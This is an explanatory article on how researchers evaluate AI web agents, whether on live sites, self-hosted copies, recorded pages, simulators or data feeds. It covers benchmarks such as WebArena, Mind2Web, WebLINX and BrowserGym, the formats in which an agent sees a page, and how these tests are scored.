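# Testing AI web agents in sandboxes, without live browsers or real websites

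## What is a web agent, and why test it away from the real web?

A web agent is an AI model, with its surrounding software, that carries out tasks for a person by reading and operating web pages. The person gives an instruction in ordinary language, such as to book three nights at a certain resort within a fixed budget. The agent then opens pages, enters dates, clicks buttons, and either makes the booking or explains why it couldn't. Companies sell web agents to consumers, and some firms now build tools for the agents. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents a Browser of Their Own* (2026) describes Kitesurf, a browser that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare made only for AI agents.

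Even the resort booking can involve a difficult decision. The example comes from *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), by de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, a study of how usable merchants' websites are for agents. The agent reached the resort's rate page within a few steps. The page listed a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but did not mention tax, so even after reading everything available, the agent could not tell whether the stay fitted the budget. It did not need to, because the customer wanted to be able to cancel free of charge until the day before arrival, and the exact cancellation terms ruled the offer out.

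Researchers who want to know how an agent handles such a moment can watch it on the live web, meaning the real public websites that people and companies use. Or they can put it in a sandbox, a closed environment in which its actions should have no effect outside the test. ("Should", because sandboxes sometimes leak.)

### The model and its harness

A web agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software around the model. The model takes in text, and often images, and outputs only text. The harness gives the model the current page, parses its reply, carries out the click or keystroke that the reply calls for, and keeps a history of what has happened so far.

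An observation is what the agent receives at one step. An action is one move the agent makes in response, such as clicking, typing text, scrolling or declaring the task finished. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, with every observation and action in order.

A test of an agent is therefore a test of two things at once, a point that the AI developer Anthropic makes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. If the agent books a room over budget, the model may have misread the page, or the harness may have cut the page off above the line about tax. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, ran eight models through one shared harness for this reason, and they still caution that a different harness might give different results on the same tasks. (Testers also have software of their own, which hands out the tasks, records the attempts and grades them. Anthropic gives it the confusingly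 similar name "evaluation harness".)

### What a browser does, and what the agent sees of a page

A browser is a program that fetches a web page's code and interprets it to assemble the page. It sends a request to a server, the computer that hosts the site. The server usually replies first with an HTML file, according to *Populating the page* on MDN, a reference site for web developers. HTML contains the page's text and structure. The browser then receives CSS, which controls the page's appearance; JavaScript programs, which run inside the page; and images or other media.

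Some pages are nearly empty until a browser assembles them. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues requested the home pages of 555 merchants, once with a simple program that only downloads what the server sends and once with a real, automated browser. At 20 of the sites, the simple program received an almost empty page while the browser got a full one. Presumably those pages use JavaScript to add their text after loading, and the simple program does not run JavaScript.

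A harness can show the model a page in several forms. One is the page's HTML source, which is complete but long and full of code unrelated to the task.

Another is the accessibility tree, which browsers build from the page's markup so that screen readers can describe the page to blind users. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, each entry can have a name, a description, a role (button, link, list) and a state (ticked, collapsed). The resort's booking button might appear as a button named "Reserve". The tree leaves out most colours and layout. It also leaves out a "sold out" banner that exists only as a picture, unless the site's developers gave it a text description.

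The third common form is a screenshot, which shows how the page looks, but only the part in view. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* that an observation is always partial. A screenshot contains only what is in the foreground, while the computer's actual state includes much more.

Anthropic finds that working from a page's text is fast but uses many tokens, the fragments of text that models process, while working from screenshots is slower but uses fewer. Its browser agent is meant to switch between them, using text to summarise a Wikipedia article and screenshots to find a laptop case on Amazon.

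### Why not simply use the live web?

People will use these agents on the live web, so many researchers test them there. There are several arguments against doing so, some stronger than others.

Real web pages change, which can make tasks written for them unusable. Mind2Web (Deng and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used set of 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, stored as saved pages. About a year after its release, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) checked 780 of the tasks on the live sites for *WebCanvas* and found that 96 of them, or 12%, had completely expired. If anything, that figure is low for web tasks in general, because they had already excluded every task with a time-sensitive description, such as a specific date. Of the 542 tasks in their final set, 18 needed repairs within three months.

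Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, later examined 650 Mind2Web tasks and judged 47% to be invalid or outdated. The two figures don't show decay from 12% to 47%, because the later count also includes tasks whose recorded solution no longer matches the site, some of which a person might still complete by another route. Either way, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) loses its value if it doesn't stay fixed. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark on 108 live websites, warns that its own scores will drift.

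Changes to websites also make results hard to compare over much shorter periods. Sites test different layouts on different visitors and vary by region and account, so two agents tested on the same afternoon may see different pages. If an agent books the resort in March and fails in June, the tester cannot easily tell whether the agent got worse or the resort redesigned its calendar. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) object to the live web because it changes unpredictably and nobody can study the effect of a change they do not control.

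Many site operators also turn automated visitors away, some by policy and some with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Stoltz reports in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (2026) that United Airlines recently banned AI agents from booking flights for customers. In the census of 555 merchants, the researchers used two automated visitors that openly identified themselves, and neither could read the home page at 105 sites (18.9%). The share ranged from 8% of sports and venue sites to 43% of travel sites, though the census included only 35 travel sites.

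De Valois-Franklin and colleagues note that they cannot say the sites were reacting to the announcement, because they sent no disguised visitor for comparison and some of the 105 sites failed to respond. The cause hardly matters to a tester, who can't tell from a failed booking on a live site whether the agent was unable to complete it or the site blocked it. Xue and colleagues avoided this problem by dropping sites with strong bot protection from their benchmark. Zhang and colleagues kept such obstacles in and found that agents wasted long runs of actions at anti-bot walls.

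Some actions, such as sending a message, cannot be undone. If the agent presses "Reserve", the resort may charge a card. *CAP* excludes real purchases and sent emails. Zhang and colleagues have the best answer to this problem so far. A person first completes each of their 153 tasks and marks the final request, the one that would submit the order or application. When an agent later reaches that point, software between the browser and the site intercepts and blocks the request. When they checked the software on the human runs, it blocked the marked request every time.

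This shows that live testing of purchases and applications is possible, within limits. The method protects against only one known request per task. Zhang and colleagues had to leave out tasks with several irreversible steps in a row, and real payments that offered no safe point to intervene. Everything before the final request still reaches the company's servers and can cause problems. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues kept their own visitors away from carts and booking pages because harmless-looking actions there can reserve scarce stock, create customer records or trigger messages.

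While a test agent holds a resort's last room, a real guest may be unable to book it. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, list interference with other users and breaches of the sites' rules among their reasons for avoiding live sites. They are writing about training, in which an agent learns by attempting tasks repeatedly and makes many mistakes. A single careful test run does far less harm, so the objection gets stronger as the number of runs increases.

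Measuring an agent well takes many runs, because the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) of succeeding three times in a row. To find such rates, a tester has to repeat the task from the same starting point, but nobody outside the resort can reset its website. After the first booking, there is one fewer room and the customer's account has a history. The tester also can't check the resort's database to confirm that the booking exists.

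How much it matters that a live site can't be reset depends on the question being asked. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026), a position paper, argues that a fair comparison of two models requires matching conditions but not identical runs. Repeated live runs in pairs, with the same tasks and rules for both agents, offer some control, though they don't support all the claims that a resettable site does. This seems right for tasks that only look things up, but paired runs help little with bookings, where each run changes the conditions for the next.

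### No real website, or no browser?

A test can avoid the live web in two ways, which people often confuse. The first replaces real websites but still uses a real browser. For example, the tester runs a copy of a booking site on a local machine, and the agent opens it in an ordinary browser, clicks, and gets new pages back. In *WebForge* (2026), by Yuan, Yin and colleagues, the sites are just files on disk that a browser opens. The second way removes the browser too, so the agent receives text or data and replies with a choice, without loading any pages.

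*WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks in a table with separate columns for whether a benchmark runs on live sites and whether the agent can interact with what it sees. WebArena, a well-known set of 812 tasks on copies of websites that the tester hosts, is marked no for the first and yes for the second. Mind2Web is marked no for both, although its pages came from real sites. A table in another recent paper, by Chae and colleagues, shows whether each benchmark has a browser, which WebArena does and Mind2Web does not. A program can also visit real websites without a browser, as the simple download program in the merchant census did.

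If an agent receives the resort's rates and cancellation terms as a few lines of text, its answer shows how it weighs price against flexibility, but not whether it would have found the terms on the site, where they may be two clicks away behind a small link. A local copy of the site in a real browser can test both, provided the copy includes that link.

Testers have four main kinds of substitute for the live web:

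- Recorded pages are saved copies of real pages, which a tester can show to an agent but which do not respond freely to what it does.
- Self-hosted sites are working websites that the tester runs, fills with data and can reset.
- Simulator models are language models that play the website, writing the page that would follow each action.
- Plain data feeds supply the content without the page, for instance as product records or a fixed collection of documents.

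### Realism, repeatability and safety

Zhang and colleagues describe a choice between realism and repeatability, because a sandbox can offer the same conditions every time but may not reflect how complicated real sites are, while a live site is authentic but never quite the same twice. They chose realism and accept that nobody can exactly rerun their tests. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), a paper on making live evaluation more consistent, similarly argues that sandboxes often lack the features that make real sites hard to use.

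Safety is the third consideration, and it can conflict with realism even when the tester has given up on repeatability. *CAP* runs on real websites, but its agent never has to buy anything or send an email there, so the test is milder than real use. A self-hosted shop lets the agent buy anything as often as the tester likes, but it is less realistic because it has no other customers.

A tester can deliberately put some of the live web's untidiness back into a sandbox. Ishmam and Marino built three sites, an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, and gave each one six designs from different eras of the web. The tasks and data stay the same across all six, so if an agent does worse on one design than on another, the design is the likely reason.

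## How is the observe, decide and act loop written down?

Researchers describe a web agent's work with the same few symbols whether the website is real, copied or imitated. This makes it easy to state exactly what a sandbox changes and what it leaves alone. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, gave a version that several later papers reuse. With slightly different lettering, one turn of the loop is:

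```
o  = O(s)          what the agent receives
a  = π(i, h, o)    what the agent does
s′ = T(s, a)       what the site becomes
```

The letter s stands for the state, meaning everything about the website and the browser at that moment. *WebOperator* (2025) splits it into a persistent part, such as the data on the server, and a temporary part, such as the open tabs and the scroll position. In an online shop, the number of staplers in stock is persistent, while an open pop-up is temporary.

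The agent never has direct access to the state s. It receives an observation o, which the observation function O produces from s. In practice, O is the browser plus the part of the harness that formats the page. The agent then picks an action a using its instruction i, the history h of earlier observations and actions, and the current observation o. Researchers call its decision rule a policy, π, which covers the model and the rest of the harness together. Policies usually involve some chance, so the same inputs can lead to different actions.

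The transition function T gives the next state s′ for each state and action. On WebArena's self-hosted sites, each site's code defines T, and Zhou and colleagues treat it as deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result. *WebOperator* allows for chance because some pages have content that changes by itself. On the live web, other people can also change the state, for example by buying the last stapler while the agent is still reading the page.

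The loop usually ends when the agent declares that it has finished or reaches a maximum number of steps. Most papers add a reward function, which gives 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise.

Researchers call this arrangement a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It is a decision process because each choice affects the situation in which the agent makes the next one. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so T does not need the history. "Partially observable" means that o contains less than s. If a shop's page has no basket counter, for example, it looks the same with one stapler in the basket as with two. The agent can tell these states apart only by remembering what it did, so π needs the history.

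### A short episode, as a harness might log it

Suppose the instruction is "Find the cheapest stapler and put it in the basket," and the harness shows the agent an accessibility tree with a number beside each element the agent can use. The run ends when any product enters the basket or after ten actions, a stopping rule taken from *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025).

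```
STEP 1
observation  page "Search results: stapler"
             [21] drop-down "Sort by", set to "Relevance"
             [30] link "Harrow desk stapler"     £7.40
             [31] button "Add to basket"
             [34] link "Pico pocket stapler"     £4.95
             [35] button "Add to basket"
             [38] link "Next page"
reason       The results are not in price order and there is
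             another page, so a cheaper stapler may be on it.
action       select_option('21', 'Price: low to high')

STEP 2
observation  page "Search results: stapler"
             [21] drop-down "Sort by", set to "Price: low to high"
             [44] link "Staples, box of 1,000"   £1.20
             [45] button "Add to basket"
             [48] link "Bright mini stapler"     £3.10
             [49] button "Add to basket"
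             [52] link "Pico pocket stapler"     £4.95
             [53] button "Add to basket"
             [60] link "Join our newsletter for 10% off"
             [61] button "No thanks"
reason       The cheapest item is a box of staples, not a
             stapler. The cheapest stapler costs £3.10.
action       click('49')

STEP 3
observation  page unchanged
             error: another element blocked the click on [49]
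reason       The newsletter offer is probably on top of the
             button. Close it first.
action       click('61')

STEP 4
observation  as in step 2, without [60] and [61]
reason       The offer has gone. Try the button again.
action       click('49')

END          1 item in basket, 4 actions used
```

The model writes a "reason" line before each action. These lines help a tester follow the run, but they may not accurately describe what produced the action.

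In step 2, an agent that took "cheapest" too literally would have bought a box of staples. The click in the same step failed because the newsletter offer was covering a button. The tree listed the offer after the products but didn't show that it was covering anything.

*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of the same problem, in which an agent tries to click a search button hidden behind a menu of suggestions. The paper's harness puts the browser's error message into the next observation, so the agent has a chance to correct itself.

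### What a sandbox replaces

An agent can attempt the stapler task with the same π on the live web or in any kind of sandbox. These environments differ in T, O or both.

With recorded pages, T is defined only along the path that someone recorded. If the person recording clicked "Next page" in step 1, there is a saved page for an agent that does the same, but none for an agent that sorts by price. Zhou and colleagues object to static collections of pages for this reason.

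A self-hosted shop computes T with ordinary website code. Sorting queries the shop's database, and clicking "Add to basket" changes it. T therefore covers actions the tester never thought of, including foolish ones.

A simulator model would instead write a plausible list of staplers in price order. If there is no database behind the list, the only record of the shop's state is the text so far, and the £3.10 stapler might have a different price on the next page.

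A plain data feed mainly changes O. The agent receives the products and their prices as records, without a drop-down menu or a newsletter offer. Steps 1, 3 and 4 largely disappear, and what remains is the choice between the staples and the stapler. (A tester can also keep the site as it is and alter the observation on its way to the agent, which Cherep and colleagues do to study what sways an agent's choices.)

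### BrowserGym, a common interface

The software package BrowserGym implements this separation. It first appeared alongside *WorkArena* (2024), a benchmark of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow. The agent's program receives an observation and returns an action as a line of text, and BrowserGym carries out the action in a Chromium browser. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues later connected six families of benchmarks to the same interface, so a researcher can run one agent on all of them with the same code.

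| Benchmark | What responds to the agent | Suggested step limit |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | Small self-hosted pages | 10 |
| WebArena and VisualWebArena | Self-hosted copies of larger sites | 30 |
| WorkArena | A demonstration copy of ServiceNow | 30 or 50 |
| AssistantBench | The live web | 30 |
| WebLINX | Nothing, only recorded pages | 1 |

WebLINX has a step limit of 1 because of the gap in T. BrowserGym treats each of the 31,586 recorded human actions as a separate task, and each run ends once the agent has proposed an action for that page.

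To add a new task, a researcher writes two functions. One opens the starting page and returns the instruction, and the other checks after every action whether the agent has succeeded. The package's companion, AgentLab, includes a viewer for stepping through a trajectory. AgentLab can also replay a stored sequence of actions and show how the text sent to the model differs from the original run. This is a direct way to check whether T and O have changed since the last experiment, which matters most for benchmarks on live sites.

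*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) still follows BrowserGym's conventions for actions and adds others for audio and video.

### What each observation format leaves out

Here is the £3.10 stapler in three text formats:

```
page source         <div class="card"><a href="/p/318">Bright mini
                    stapler</a><span class="price">£3.10</span>
                    <button id="b318">Add to basket</button></div>

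accessibility tree  [48] link "Bright mini stapler"   £3.10
                    [49] button "Add to basket"

structured data     name: Bright mini stapler; price: 3.10
```

The formats differ greatly in length. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) found in *Read More, Think More* that page source averaged about 56,700 tokens per step on WorkArena's simplest tasks, compared with 6,700 for the accessibility tree. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues point out that even page source does not fully convey how the page looks, including which elements overlap.

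The quality of an accessibility tree depends on the site's markup. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) found that, in a collection of app screens used in research on computer-use agents, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. For input controls, the figure was 73%. The paper treats these figures as upper bounds, and they come from apps rather than websites. Still, an agent that relied only on trees with gaps like these would often find a field without knowing what to type in it.

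Some pages also draw their content on a canvas, an area that a program fills in like a picture, and *Region4Web* (2026) notes that these pages provide weak cues in the tree. Pop-ups cause trouble too, as in the stapler episode. According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), an agent may click on things in the background while a dialog is open, or fail to work out which control opens a hidden date picker.

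A screenshot would have shown the newsletter offer immediately, but it leaves out the options in a closed menu and the addresses behind links. The agent also has to work out the position of the button it wants to click.

Numbering the elements on the screenshot helps with that last problem. The harness draws a numbered box over each element it has identified, and the agent replies with a number. The prompt in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) includes a numbered screenshot, a tree that uses the same numbers, and a warning that some elements in the tree may be missing from the screenshot. A button that the harness fails to recognise presumably gets no number.

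Structured data replaces the page. WebShop, an early simulated shop, had observations designed for shopping and a short list of actions, such as searching and buying. *WEBSERV* (2025) argues that such a design needs a long prompt to explain it and does not carry over to other tasks.

None of these formats conveys timing well. The agent receives a snapshot after each action, so it misses any message that appears and fades between two snapshots, and a page that is still loading can look like an empty one. BrowserGym includes an action that waits for a chosen number of seconds, which gives the page time to finish loading.

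Researchers disagree about whether text or images make agents more robust. Sager and colleagues recommend images, because pixels have the same form everywhere while page source differs greatly from site to site. Ishmam and Marino found the opposite when they tested small open models on six designs of the same sites. Qwen-3 VL 8B's success rate varied by about 19 percentage points across the designs with numbered screenshots (from 2.6% to 21.4%), but by only about 8 points with either text format. With plain screenshots, the model completed only 0.6% of tasks.

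This is good evidence about those models on those sites, but it isn't conclusive. Sager and colleagues worry about inconsistent markup on real sites, and a site that researchers built for an experiment may well have cleaner markup than most. *Region4Web* mentions that WebArena's trees are consistently good, whereas their quality varies on real sites. Agents that read the tree may therefore perform better in sandboxes than they would on real sites.

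The best text format depends on the model. In *Read More, Think More*, replacing the tree with page source raised GPT-5.1's success rate at its high reasoning setting from 55.8% to 73.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 52.4% to 67.0%. The same change lowered the success rate of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, from 46.4% to 27.6%.

Failed clicks may be part of the explanation. The page source in this experiment included styling information about which elements lie on top of others, and the stronger models had fewer blocked clicks like the one in step 2 when they were given this source. The weaker model more often tried to use element numbers that did not exist. Enomoto and colleagues did not test the explanation by removing only the styling information, so it remains a reasonable guess.

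### Actions, memory and the step limit

BrowserGym's standard actions are typical of what an agent can do:

| Kind of action | Examples |
|---|---|
| On a numbered element | click, hover, fill, clear, select_option, drag_and_drop, upload_file |
| At a position on the screen | mouse_click, mouse_move, keyboard_type |
| Tabs | new_tab, tab_focus, tab_close |
| Moving between pages | goto, go_back, go_forward |
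| Other | scroll, noop (wait), send_msg_to_user, report_infeasible |

Each of these is implemented as Python code. BrowserGym can let an agent write such code itself, which is more flexible, but then the tester's machine runs whatever the model has written. A fixed list is safer, and it is easier for the model to use. Zhou and colleagues point out that numbering the elements turns the problem of where to click into a choice from a known set of options.

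The list of actions also limits which decisions an agent can express. Cherep and colleagues allow nine actions, none of which declares the task finished or impossible. An agent that would reject both products has to use up its ten actions to avoid choosing one. That is reasonable in an experiment about which product agents choose, but the results cannot show how often an agent would have bought nothing.

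When an agent can give up, the wording of its instructions can greatly affect its results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if it believed a task was impossible, and it gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Without that instruction, its overall success rate rose from 11.7% to 14.4%, but it recognised only 44% of the impossible tasks instead of 78%. GPT-4 is now a very old model, but the wording still matters to testers because the prompt is part of the policy π.

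In the formal loop, the agent can use its entire history. Real harnesses usually shorten it, because a few dozen full pages would not fit in many models' context windows. Ishmam and Marino keep only the latest page and everything the model has written so far. Cherep and colleagues ask the model to write itself short notes before each action.

Memory matters even in the stapler episode, where the page in step 3 was identical to the one in step 2. Without an error message or a memory of the previous step, an agent would have had no reason not to click the same button again. *Read More, Think More* tested the effect of memory by adding earlier observations to the prompt. Adding the previous four raised GPT-5.1's success rate by 3 points, to 58.8%. It raised the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ran with a small reasoning budget, by 11 points, to 39.4%. Agents with more history tended to repeat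 their last action less often. Sending only the changes between one page and the next worked about as well in most cases and used roughly a third as many tokens.

The step limit can decide whether a run counts as a success. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues suggest 30 steps for WorkArena's simplest tasks. *Read More, Think More* used the same tasks with a limit of 15, the default in its software, and counted longer runs as failures. An agent that needs 18 steps to finish a task would fail only under the 15-step limit, so success rates from the two papers are not directly comparable.

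### An experiment on what the agent needs to see

Because page source is so long, many harnesses shorten it before the model receives it. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, May 2026) compared 11 ways of doing this in 32 configurations, using 33 WorkArena tasks and 300 recorded steps from WebLINX. Some methods used simple rules, some ranked elements by their similarity to the task, and some used another language model to choose what to keep.

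Running every configuration on the WorkArena tasks with one model took 232 hours of computing time, so the team looked for a shortcut. They collected successful runs by three models and asked each model, at every step, which parts of the page were relevant to its action. Then they went back to a step, deleted those parts and let the agent continue. If it failed in two separate runs, they narrowed the deletion down, piece by piece, to a smallest set that still caused the failure. (On WorkArena they saved time in this narrowing stage by checking only whether the agent repeated the same wrong action.)

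They call the result a minimal failure set. In the stapler episode, it might be just the text "£3.10". The real sets were nearly as small, averaging 1.9 pieces of a page on WorkArena and 1.5 on WebLINX.

A reduction method's "coverage" is the share of these sets that it keeps whole. Calculating it doesn't require running an agent, so the WorkArena comparison took 48 minutes instead of 232 hours. The team used Spearman's rank correlation to test whether methods with higher coverage also lead to more completed tasks. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated.

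| | WorkArena | WebLINX |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal failure sets | 59 | 42 |
| Correlation of coverage with success rate | 0.889 | 0.707 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.827 to 0.913 | 0.557 to 0.786 |
| Correlation after allowing for how much of the page remains | 0.875 | 0.791 |

The last row addresses the objection that a method which keeps more of the page will score higher on both measures anyway. The success rates came from two models that did not produce the sets, which helps address the worry that the sets might reflect the habits of the models that did. When the team took coverage from some types of WorkArena task and success rates from others, the correlation still averaged 0.838.

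These correlations describe how 32 configurations rank and do not predict whether an agent will complete a particular task. The deletions are stronger evidence that observations affect success, because the team changed one thing and the run then failed. Still, agents can often cope with the deletions. On WorkArena, deleting what the model had called relevant made both attempts fail at only 81 of the 321 steps tested. At the other steps, the agent presumably found another route or had named things it didn't need.

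Agents also need different information from the page on different benchmarks. When Enomoto and colleagues removed all visible text from the pages, coverage fell by 59.5% on WebLINX but by only 30.5% on WorkArena, where details in the code, such as the current value of a field, mattered more. The best compromise they found was a pruning program tuned separately for each benchmark. On WorkArena it kept about a fifth of the page source and made each step 2.2 times faster, but the agent completed only 84% as many tasks as with the whole page.

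## What can recorded web pages show about an agent's decisions?

A recording contains only the pages that somebody visited, so testers usually keep the agent on the recorded path. They show it one page, ask for its next action and compare the answer with what the person did. Then they show it the next recorded page, whatever the agent answered.

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of this kind. The researchers hired crowdworkers to think up tasks for popular websites and carry them out in a browser that recorded their actions. At each step, the worker picked an element and then an operation (click, type or select an option), and the software saved the page's code, layout and network traffic. The researchers checked all 2,411 demonstrations and discarded 61. They removed unnecessary steps from 187 of the rest and reworded 390 task descriptions to match what the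 workers had done.

Here is how the stapler task might look as a recorded test, if the person sorted by price, closed the newsletter offer and added the £3.10 stapler to the basket:

```
QUESTION 1   page      results in order of relevance
             history   none
             answer    select "Price: low to high"

QUESTION 2   page      results in price order, offer open
             history   sorted by price
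             answer    click "No thanks"

QUESTION 3   page      results in price order, offer gone
             history   sorted by price, closed the offer
             answer    click "Add to basket" (Bright mini stapler)
```

Every question comes with the correct history of earlier actions, so an early mistake can't affect later answers, and the tester can see which decisions in a task cause trouble. For example, if the agent answers "Next page" to question 1 when it should have sorted by price, question 2 still presents a history in which it sorted by price.

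### Scores for steps and scores for tasks

Deng and colleagues use four measures. Element accuracy is the share of steps at which the agent picks an acceptable element. Operation F1 gives partial credit for overlap between the words of the agent's operation, including any text it would type, and those of the recorded operation. The other two measures are the shares of steps and of tasks that succeed. A step succeeds only if both the element and the operation are right, and a task succeeds only if all its steps do.

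The last condition is hard to meet. The model with the best step score, a fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, got 52.0% of steps right on new tasks from familiar websites but only 5.2% of whole tasks. A smaller version of the same model got slightly fewer steps right (50.3%) but more whole tasks (7.1%). The gap in whole tasks is only about five out of 252 and may be due to chance, but a higher step score doesn't guarantee a higher task score.

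Some simple arithmetic shows how sensitive the task score is. Suppose an agent agrees with the recording at 90% of steps, and a task has eight steps. Now suppose that half of the disagreements were valid alternatives, so that the agent was really right 95% of the time:

```
agreement with the recording    0.90⁸ ≈ 0.43
allowing valid alternatives     0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66
```

A scoring fault that affects one step in twenty lowers the task score by 23 percentage points.

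Both lines assume that steps are independent and equally hard, which is false in practice. Mind2Web tasks average 7.3 actions, and 0.52 to the power of 7.3 is about 0.8%, well below the 5.2% that Deng and colleagues measured. Presumably errors cluster in the hard tasks, and short tasks pull the average up. The formula shows how small faults add up, but I wouldn't trust it to convert a step score into a task score.

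*ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that the Mind2Web benchmark sometimes marked its agent wrong for choosing an element that did the same thing as the recorded one but sat deeper in the page's code. Mind2Web also requires an agent to type straight into a field, while this agent clicked on the field first. Neither difference would normally matter on a real site.

Lù, Kasner and Reddy (2024), in *WebLINX*, tried to soften the scoring. Their recordings come from eight trained annotators working in pairs, in which one person gave instructions by chat and the other operated the browser. The 2,337 demonstrations cover 155 websites and average 43 turns. If the agent chooses the wrong kind of action at a turn, it scores 0. Otherwise the score depends on the action:

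| Recorded action | Score for the turn |
|---|---|
| Click an element or submit a form | Overlap between the chosen element and the recorded one |
| Send a chat message or load an address | Similarity of the text or address |
| Type text into a field | Overlap multiplied by text similarity |

Overlap is the area the two elements share, divided by the total area they cover together. If the person clicked a 100-by-40-pixel button and the agent chose the 60-by-20-pixel label inside it, the score is 1,200 / 4,000, or 0.3, even though the agent's click would have worked. Partial credit therefore reduces the problem of equivalent answers but doesn't solve it.

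WebLINX has no success rate for whole tasks, because the person's goal develops during the conversation and there is no fixed end state to compare with. Its overall score is the average over all turns, which Sager and colleagues call micro averaging. Mind2Web averages within each task first and then across tasks, which they call macro averaging. The two methods can give very different scores. If an agent gets both steps of a two-step task right and four steps of an eight-step task, its macro average is 75% and its micro average is 60%.

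### The same agents on recorded and live pages

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence of how far recordings understate what an agent can do. It compares agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks, using both recorded pages and live sites. The paper's own agent, SeeAct, used GPT-4V to describe the next action from a screenshot, then matched the description to an element on the page. On the live sites, a person watched each run, stopped harmful actions and judged whether the agent had completed the task.

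| Agent | Recorded, no wrong steps allowed | Recorded, one wrong step allowed | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on Mind2Web | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, with a person locating the elements | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

Sager and colleagues cite this result as a rise from 12% to 36%. The figures in the original table are 12.2% and 37.8%, and the 12.2% includes tasks with one wrong step. SeeAct completed 3 of the 90 tasks on recorded pages when no wrong steps were allowed, compared with 34 on live pages.

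Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that a task often has several workable plans, while the recording contains only one. Sager and colleagues therefore treat the strict offline score as a lower bound on the true success rate. All four rows of the table are consistent with this.

I think the first row is more worrying, because recordings can rank agents in the wrong order as well as score them too low. Flan-T5-XL scored 24.4% on recorded pages with one error allowed, but only 8.9% on live sites. It had trained on Mind2Web's demonstrations, so it had probably learned the habits of the workers who recorded them, which help in matching a recording but may help less on a real site. Anyone choosing between Flan-T5-XL and SeeAct on either offline column would have picked Flan-T5-XL, but SeeAct completed about four times as many live tasks.

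The comparison is imperfect because the team updated dates in the live tasks, replaced some tasks that website changes had broken, and had a person judge success only in the live tests. These differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 31 tasks out of 90.

On live pages, the agents could also recover from their mistakes. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4V detected that a phone number was in the wrong format and proposed a correction. Mind2Web offers few opportunities for this because its makers removed unnecessary steps from the recorded histories. It also penalises exploration, because opening a menu just to see what is in it counts as an error unless the worker did the same. Actions on a saved page have no consequences, so a tester can't find out whether the agent would notice a mistake such as ordering two staplers instead of one.

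For these reasons, researchers have moved towards live benchmarks, as Dong and colleagues note, including Online-Mind2Web, a successor to Mind2Web. Recordings remain useful for training agents to imitate people and for comparing components with few resources, such as the page-shortening methods that Enomoto and colleagues tested on WebLINX. Sager and colleagues recommend reporting the step score as a reproducible proxy, along with live success where possible.

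### One decision, many samples

Recorded pages provide better evidence about a single decision than about a whole task. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) points out that agents' hallucinations, such as inventing a button, vary between runs and are hard to trace, partly because an interactive environment gives the agent different inputs each time. A recorded page and a fixed history keep the inputs the same, so the tester can repeat the same decision point a hundred times.

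Suppose the model sees the sorted stapler page 100 times and chooses the £3.10 stapler 70 times and the box of staples 30 times. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the model's underlying rate of choosing the stapler probably lies between 61% and 79%. A single run would have shown only one choice, so it could not have revealed that the model's choices vary.

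The tester can then edit one detail, for instance by adding a line to the history in which the user mentions already owning staples, and sample another 100 times. If the model now chooses the stapler 90 times, the edit very probably caused the change, because chance alone rarely produces a 20-point gap between two samples of this size. The experiment takes 200 model calls and doesn't require a browser.

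The edited page and history have to agree, or the model may react to the contradiction instead of the intended change. The inference engine, which is the software that runs the model, also has to stay fixed. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* notes that the same model can give different outputs for the same input under different inference engines.

### Branching from a saved point

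An edit can change the agent's next action, but nobody recorded the pages needed to follow that action further. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) measured how quickly two runs diverge. The researchers removed an agent's original first action from its list of options and ran the agent again. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs in only 28.1% of pairs. The pages reached in the two runs had a word overlap of 0.52, meaning that about half of the distinct words on the two pages appeared on both.

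The runs had to diverge at first because the edit forced a different first move. But they rarely converged again immediately, so a recording of the first run would have been little help in testing the second.

To follow a branch, a tester needs an environment that can save and restore its full state. Several 2026 studies use this method with agents that call software tools. The studies don't focus on websites, but the method should also work on any site whose full state the tester can save and restore.

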